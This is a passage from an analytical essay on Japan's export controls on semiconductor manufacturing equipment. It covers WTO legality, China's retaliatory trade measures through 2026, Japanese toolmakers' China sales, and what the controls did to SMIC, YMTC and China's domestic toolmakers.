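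The military-supply clause suits Japan better because it resembles the test METI says it applies, but the scope of the word "indirectly" is unclear. If it includes a machine whose chips might end up in a missile, the clause covers much of modern industry. If it doesn't, METI would need some evidence about the particular customer. Svetlicinii and Su, in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, describe the treatment of such dual-use goods as unsettled. Kometani, in *Economic Security in the WTO Agreement*, is stricter than the panels have been. He would allow any security restriction on military trade and, outside wartime, none on non-military trade. Kawase (2025), in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions on China*, asks whether the exception can cover not only narrow controls but also an effort to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

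On balance, China has a good argument that the rule breaches Article XI, and probably Article I. The outcome would depend on a clause that no panel has applied to chipmaking tools. Japan's case-by-case review gives it a better defence than the United States would have, provided METI approves civilian sales in practice.

### The case China didn't bring

China filed a WTO complaint against the United States in December 2022. According to Jaffe, the complaint had not reached a panel by the time he wrote, although China had expanded it three times. With Japan, China only raised the matter at the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023. It asked Japan, the Netherlands and the United States whether they had an agreement on chip exports and, if so, to notify the WTO of it for review.

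The United States replied that the council was the wrong place to discuss national security. Japan said it had long maintained strict controls under FEFTA to protect international peace and security, consistent with WTO agreements (Kanth, 2023, *Trade*; Feng, 2023, *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify*). China's complaint about secrecy had some merit, because the three governments never published their understanding. The complaint is weaker against Japan's rule, which METI published in draft. MOFCOM said in May that Chinese industries had submitted comments.

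Global Times described the April step as a "lawsuit" against Japan, but a WTO dispute begins with a formal request for consultations, and neither account of the meeting mentions one.

A WTO case against Japan would have been more promising for China than its case against the United States. The WTO's appeals body has stopped functioning, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. But Japan had just joined an alternative appeal system, set up by China, the EU and others, which makes a final ruling against it possible. China may have held back to protect relations with Tokyo, or because it feared a ruling on export licences that other countries could use against its own.

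### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023, twenty days before the Japanese rule took effect, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Manufacturers use the two metals in specialised chips, optical fibre and infrared equipment.

China's official reason closely resembled Nishimura's. Spokesperson Shu Jueting said that the metals had both military and civilian uses, that other major countries controlled them too, and that the measure "does not target any specific country" (MOFCOM, 2023). Shu also said that MOFCOM would approve exports that met the rules. Anyone who rejects this justification from Japan has little reason to accept it from China, and China's licence requirement raises the same question under Article XI.

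The only evidence for a link to Japan's rule is the timing, which also fits Dutch and US actions. The Dutch government had published its own equipment rule on 30 June, and Washington was considering tighter controls on AI chips. Shu said that China had given advance notice through its export-control dialogues with the United States and the EU, and she didn't mention Japan. It is plausible that China was retaliating against the three-country effort as a whole, but only a guess that it was targeting Japan in particular.

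### The 2024 warning and the 2025 additions

In *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (2024), Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. China had already temporarily suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, after a maritime clash.

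The foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the threat. In the answer Dawn printed, Mao said that China opposed technological blockades and that its own export controls were "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory".

The United States took China's threat seriously enough to work with Japan on mineral supplies. At the time, it wanted Japan to limit repairs to restricted machines already in China. Japan still has no general control on such repairs. China's threat may be one reason, although Japan's narrow legal powers over services would be enough to explain it.

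Despite China's opposition, METI proposed adding more items to the list in January 2025 and announced the final version on 3 April. MOFCOM said the same day that it strongly opposed the additions, urged Japan to correct its "wrongdoing" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025). China took its major steps against Japan in 2026, after a dispute over a different issue.

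### The measures of 2026

In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In early January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) for military purposes, and the next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking gas. The ban might affect 40 percent of Chinese exports to Japan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan's Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026). Japan called the ban "absolutely unacceptable", according to DW's *China squeezes Japan on dual-use exports amid Taiwan spat* (2026).

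China began naming Japanese organisations on 24 February and named 40 more on 29 June. Twenty of the 40 went on a control list, which bars Chinese exporters from sending them any dual-use goods. It also bars foreigners from passing them dual-use goods of Chinese origin, though China has condemned American rules for a similar reach beyond US borders. The other twenty went on a watch list. According to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026), exporters to these organisations must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods won't strengthen Japan's military, and MOFCOM's review has no time limit.

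MOFCOM said it aimed to curb Japan's "neo-militarism", according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). The names fit that aim, since the control list includes the National Institute for Defense Studies, three military research centres and several Mitsubishi defence contractors. The best-known name on the watch list is Mitsui E&S, an engineering company. Neither account mentions chipmaking equipment, and nothing else links the lists to METI's rule.

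The controls may have effects beyond their stated aim. MOFCOM said that normal trade would continue, but Japanese business groups complained that civilian companies were already having trouble buying rare earths. Global Times' *Law-abiding and trustworthy Japanese entities have no need to worry* (2026) reports that this complaint was put to the foreign ministry. In October Japan reportedly asked for American help with a possible shortage of yttrium, one of the rare earths. Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) reports that Mao again gave remilitarisation and nuclear weapons as the reason for the controls. Toyota's 2024 fear had nearly come true, but because of disputes over Taiwan and defence rather than chipmaking equipment.

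The gas investigation concerns dichlorosilane, which chip factories use to deposit thin films. MOFCOM opened it at the request of Chinese producers, who said the price of Japanese imports had fallen 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China announces another new trade measure against Japan as tensions rise*. A falling price doesn't prove dumping, which means selling abroad for less than at home or below cost. On 7 September 2026, MOFCOM made a preliminary finding of dumping and of harm to Chinese producers.

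Since the next day, importers have had to pay deposits of 80.8 percent on gas from Denal Silane and 99.2 percent on gas from Shin-Etsu Chemical and all other Japanese suppliers. Under MOFCOM's Notice No. 37, the deposit is the customs value multiplied by the rate, plus value-added tax on that amount. At the standard 13 percent tax, the deposit on a 1 million yuan shipment from Shin-Etsu is 1 million × 0.992 × 1.13, or about 1.12 million yuan. The deposits are provisional until a final ruling.

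ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that Japan's government protested and promised to "respond appropriately", and traces the tension to Takaichi's remarks. Of the 2026 measures, this one is the closest to the equipment dispute, because it affects a Japanese supplier to the chip industry and 11 of METI's original 23 items are deposition tools, but no official statement or report connects the two.

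China also has a commercial motive for the anti-dumping deposits, one that doesn't depend on Taiwan or METI's export controls. Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, expects the deposits to push Chinese chip factories towards domestic suppliers. Until those suppliers can match the purest Japanese gas, Chinese chipmakers will bear part of the cost.

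## What happened to toolmakers' sales and to Chinese chipmaking

Nishimura predicted that the controls would have a limited effect on Japanese companies, while his critics feared they would hurt sales in China, the companies' largest foreign market. Sales to China then rose sharply for almost two years, which neither side had predicted.

### Tokyo Electron and the other Japanese firms

Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest toolmaker, with strong positions in deposition, etching and resist coating. Its financial year ends in March, so the year to March 2023 was its last full year before the rule took effect.

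| Year to March | Total sales (billion yen) | Sales to China | Sales elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,209 | 527 | 1,682 | 24% |
| 2024 | 1,831 | over 732 | under 1,099 | over 40% |
| 2025 | 2,432 | 1,020 | 1,412 | 42% |

The totals come from Tokyo Electron's securities report for the year to March 2025. The 2023 China figure is from Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023), and the 2025 figure is from Stock Analysis' *Tokyo Electron Limited (FRA:TKY)*. For 2024, the company said only that China accounted for more than 40 percent of sales (*TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*), so the yen figures for that year are limits.

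Tokyo Electron's total sales fell by 17 percent in the year the rule took effect, but the whole fall came from outside China, which suggests that the controls did not cause it. Sales were also almost 8 percent higher than the company's forecast for the year, which Digitimes reported in August 2023 as 1,700 billion yen.

China's share peaked at about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024. It had fallen to 27 percent in January to March 2026, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site that draws on Nikkei's reporting. The share for the year to March 2026 was 34.1 percent, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

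Other Japanese firms depended on China to a similar degree. Screen, which makes cleaning machines, made about 40 percent of its sales there in the half-year to September 2025. Group revenue at Nikon, Japan's only maker of immersion scanners, rose from 628 billion yen to 717 billion in the year the rule began, but that total includes cameras, so it is a poor measure of scanner sales.

In October 2025, the US House select committee on China reported that five toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of their combined sales. The committee partly blamed gaps between American, Japanese and Dutch export rules.

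### How sales could rise under a control

Chinese buyers bought some tools early to get ahead of export controls. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July and the Dutch one on 1 September, and the import total doesn't show which deadline influenced buyers more.

Chinese factories kept buying heavily after those deadlines passed. In early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China, twice the share that Mao had cited a year before. The factories were apparently also buying ahead of controls that didn't exist yet. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper by Gregory Allen, considers this the most likely explanation, since Washington had said it would update its rules every year. The chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch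 toolmaker, said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" everything they had bought. Some of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

Chinese companies were also building many factories for older chips, and Japan's list mostly doesn't cover the equipment those factories need. Tokyo Electron cited this construction when China reached 46.9 percent of its sales in the last quarter of 2023. METI controls coaters designed for EUV resist, for example, but a factory that uses immersion lithography doesn't need one, and Tokyo Electron can sell it an ordinary resist coater without a list-control licence.

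Some of the sales may have been of listed tools that METI had licensed for export. The companies' published sales figures don't separate listed tools from unlisted ones, so outsiders can't tell how large the listed share was.

Backfilling, in which Chinese buyers switch from American to Japanese suppliers, was probably less common than Washington feared. Large-scale switching should have hurt American sales in China, but CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Individual customers may still have switched, particularly those that American firms could no longer supply.

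### The fall since 2025

The boom has ended. In the year to March 2026, Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco together sold China 1.47 trillion yen of equipment, 12 percent less than the year before. Nikkei called it their first ever fall, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). (The headline has 10 percent and the text 12.)

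The fall was uneven in a way that might seem to suggest that the controls caused it. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai make tools for building circuits on the wafer, which METI's list covers, and their China sales fell by nearly 20 percent. Advantest and Disco, whose machines test, cut and grind chips, grew. METI's ten additional tool entries also took effect in May 2025, two months into that financial year.

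But China's share of sales also fell at foreign firms under other rules. In January to March 2026, it was 7 percentage points lower than a year earlier at Tokyo Electron and 8 points lower at ASML. *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share at Lam Research, an American firm under the strictest rules of the three, fell from 43 percent in the September quarter of 2025 to 35 percent in the same quarter of 2026. Three similar falls under three different sets of rules suggest a common cause, though Lam's share varies a lot between quarters (it was 26 percent in June), which weakens the comparison.

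China's share of toolmakers' sales fell partly because other markets grew. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, almost exactly what it bought in 2024, while the world total rose 15 percent and Taiwan's purchases rose 90 percent, according to SEAJ (2026), Japan's equipment industry association. This reduced China's share of the world market from 42 percent to 37 percent. A toolmaker whose sales grew in line with each market would also have seen its China share fall.

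But that can't account for a 20 percent drop in yen. Tokyo Electron's China share had already fallen to 34.3 percent in early 2025, and the company's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* attributed this to shipments pulled forward into earlier quarters and to newer customers whose spending had peaked. Kokusai's revenue fell in the year to March 2026 partly because its sales of memory-chip tools in China returned to normal, according to Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Competition is the other likely cause, since China's total spending held steady while Japanese suppliers got less of it.

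The lost sales have not left Tokyo Electron worse off. According to cnyes' *Tokyo Electron高管談如何彌補中國市場的下滑*, its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said in late 2025 that tools for advanced chips would reach nearly 40 percent of sales in the year to March 2027, enough to offset the decline in China. Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) reports that the company forecast in October that operating profit would rise 87 percent that year, to 1.17 trillion yen.

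ASML's Dassen gave a reason to expect this in July 2024, in remarks that CSIS quotes. He said ASML bases its sales forecasts on how many wafers the world will need, regardless of which country makes them. If a control stops a Chinese factory from making advanced chips, a Taiwanese or Korean factory buys the machines instead. The argument works for advanced tools, but not when a Chinese customer replaces a Japanese machine with a Chinese one.

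The Japanese rule has probably cost Japanese firms little so far. It must have blocked or deterred some sales, but too few to distinguish from the effects of stockpiling, the AI boom and the growth of Chinese competitors.

### SMIC's advanced chips

On 29 August 2023, 37 days after the rule took effect, Huawei began selling a phone whose main processor SMIC had made at 7 nm. The phone is poor evidence about Japan's rule, although many people took it as proof that export controls had failed. A wafer spends roughly three months in a factory, so SMIC must have started those chips before the rule took effect. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had already found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022.

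SMIC did this without EUV. The formula in METI's list gives 35.7 nm for a good immersion machine, roughly the narrowest line it could ever print in one exposure. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip is around 20 nm wide ("7 nm" is a label, not the size of any particular part). One way around this limit is to split a layer over several exposures. The other is to print a line, deposit a film along both sides and etch the original line away, leaving two thin lines in its place.

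Both methods require more passes through deposition and etching tools. Each pass takes time and can add defects, so yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) tends to fall.

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that SMIC had used tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research, bought before the American restrictions of October 2022. The scanners came from ASML. The Dutch government didn't require licences for immersion machines until September 2023, and then let ASML deliver some of the newer models under licence until the end of that year. Many Japanese tools that such a production line needs, including ordinary resist coaters, were never on METI's list. The American rule is meant to close this gap by restricting equipment according to what a factory makes, but a company can order equipment for an older plant and move it later, a weakness that TrendForce also describes.

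SMIC has since made limited progress. In December 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in Huawei's newest phones was made with a SMIC process called N+3. It packs transistors more densely than the 7 nm process but less densely than the 5 nm processes of Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC began mass-producing 5 nm chips in 2020.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates are uncertain. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's best AI processors were usable, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. In August 2025, the newspaper reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Huawei's shipments don't reliably indicate SMIC's output, because Huawei had also obtained a large stock of processor dies that TSMC made for an intermediary.

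The lack of an EUV scanner seems to be SMIC's biggest obstacle, and it predates Japan's controls. Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for SMIC's machine in July 2019. METI's five EUV-related items can hardly have slowed SMIC, which has no EUV scanner to use them with. They would start to matter if China built its own scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a working prototype of the light source and optics, though it had not yet made a chip.

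Nikon is a small supplier next to ASML, but without METI's control on immersion scanners, SMIC could have turned to Nikon for the machines that the Dutch stopped licensing. Preventing this may be the rule's most useful effect on logic chips, and it wouldn't be visible in sales figures. The controls on deposition and etching equipment probably have some effect too, since SMIC has to repeat those steps. Nobody has published a measurement that separates their effect from that of the American controls on similar machines.

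### The memory makers

YMTC was selling a 232-layer memory chip by late 2022, far above the 128 layers at which the American controls begin. The US government put the company on the Entity List that December. CSIS judged in 2024 that American controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in this kind of memory but was unsure how long the setback would last. It doesn't seem to have lasted very long, since in early 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC chip with about 270 working layers.

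In 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the project. Japanese tools were an obvious alternative, at least until 2023. METI's list now covers etchers that cut very deep, narrow holes, the hardest step in stacking memory layers, so memory production is one of the areas where the Japanese rule could do serious harm. The 270-layer chip shows only that the rule had not stopped YMTC by then.

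TechInsights found 16 nm chips from the DRAM maker CXMT in memory modules on sale in January 2025. These chips are more advanced than the 18 nm threshold in American export controls. However, the United States had left CXMT off the Entity List when it greatly expanded the list in December 2024, and Japan has no comparable list for chipmakers. CXMT could therefore keep buying much of what it needed, which is consistent with Kokusai's unusually high sales of DRAM tools in China before 2025. This makes CXMT's progress weak evidence about what a strict control would do.

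### Did controls speed up China's own toolmakers?

Critics of the controls argue that cutting China off creates Chinese competitors that then take business from foreign toolmakers. A Chinese factory has little reason to try a worse local machine while it can buy the best foreign one. Once it fears losing that access, it has more reason to buy from a local supplier, which then gets revenue and a place to test its tools.

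Allen replied in the 2024 CSIS paper that the policy came first. A Chinese government roadmap of 2015 already set targets for replacing foreign tools:

| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Half of 90–32 nm process equipment made in China | 2020 |
| 30 percent of 20–14 nm process equipment made in China | 2025 |
| A Chinese immersion lithography machine | 2025 |
| A Chinese EUV machine | 2030 |

Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, also received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before Japan's controls. Allen added up research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. He also points out that China came to dominate solar cells and electric cars, although the United States imposed no restrictions in those industries.

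This refutes the claim that China would have stayed content with foreign tools, but it doesn't show that the controls made no difference. A government can have a target for years and only get companies to act on it after a scare, as happened with YMTC. Allen concedes that the American action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders. He also says that his reading of the research figures is only one plausible interpretation. Slower growth after 2021 might mean that the controls denied Chinese toolmakers foreign parts and advice, or that their customers were stockpiling foreign machines.

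The market has changed a good deal since he wrote. For 2023 he put Chinese firms' share of equipment purchases in China at 9.6 percent, and cited a rival estimate of 15. 芯智讯 gives newer figures from MIR, a research firm, which separate the tools by type:

| Chinese suppliers' share of purchases in China | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools for making circuits on the wafer | 10% | 21% |
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
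| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| Assembly, packaging and testing tools | 19% | 36% |

A Chinese industry association put the overall share at about 35 percent in early 2026. That figure seems to be based on a different method from the estimate a few months earlier, so the 14-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

The last row weakens the critics' case, because Chinese suppliers also nearly doubled their share in assembly and testing, which none of Japan's original 23 items covers. Something other than controls on particular machines must explain this, perhaps subsidies, simpler technology or a general preference for buying Chinese. But the etching figures fit the critics' case, since Chinese firms gained most there and it is a heavily controlled field in which American and Japanese firms are strong. The pattern is too mixed to settle the argument for either side.

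China also now requires chipmakers to buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, and the government is expected to raise this to about 70 percent for older nodes by 2027, according to the Japanese trade publication Newswitch, cited by TrendForce. The quota takes business from Japanese firms even when METI would have licensed the sale. It is probably both a way to enforce the 2015 plan and a response to the controls.

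Chinese tools are still well behind. Newswitch reported that Naura was mass-producing etchers for 28 nm and that AMEC, its main Chinese rival, was testing 14 nm tools at SMIC. SMEE, a Shanghai company, had an immersion scanner for 28 nm in verification, where a customer checks whether a machine is good enough for production. The 2015 roadmap's target was to have one before 2025.

The effect of Japan's rule is hard to isolate because Chinese companies were already reacting to the American rule nine months before Japan's existed. CSIS argues that, in general, partial controls give China nearly as much incentive to replace foreign tools as full controls would, but do much less to stop it from doing so. This applies to Japan's rule, which still lets Japanese firms sell unlisted parts to Chinese toolmakers.

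METI's most recent additions to the list, made in May 2025, may have more effect. They include tools for ion implantation and for inspection and measurement, two fields in which Chinese suppliers still have less than 25 percent of their home market. Chinese factories will find those machines harder to replace than etchers, at least for now.
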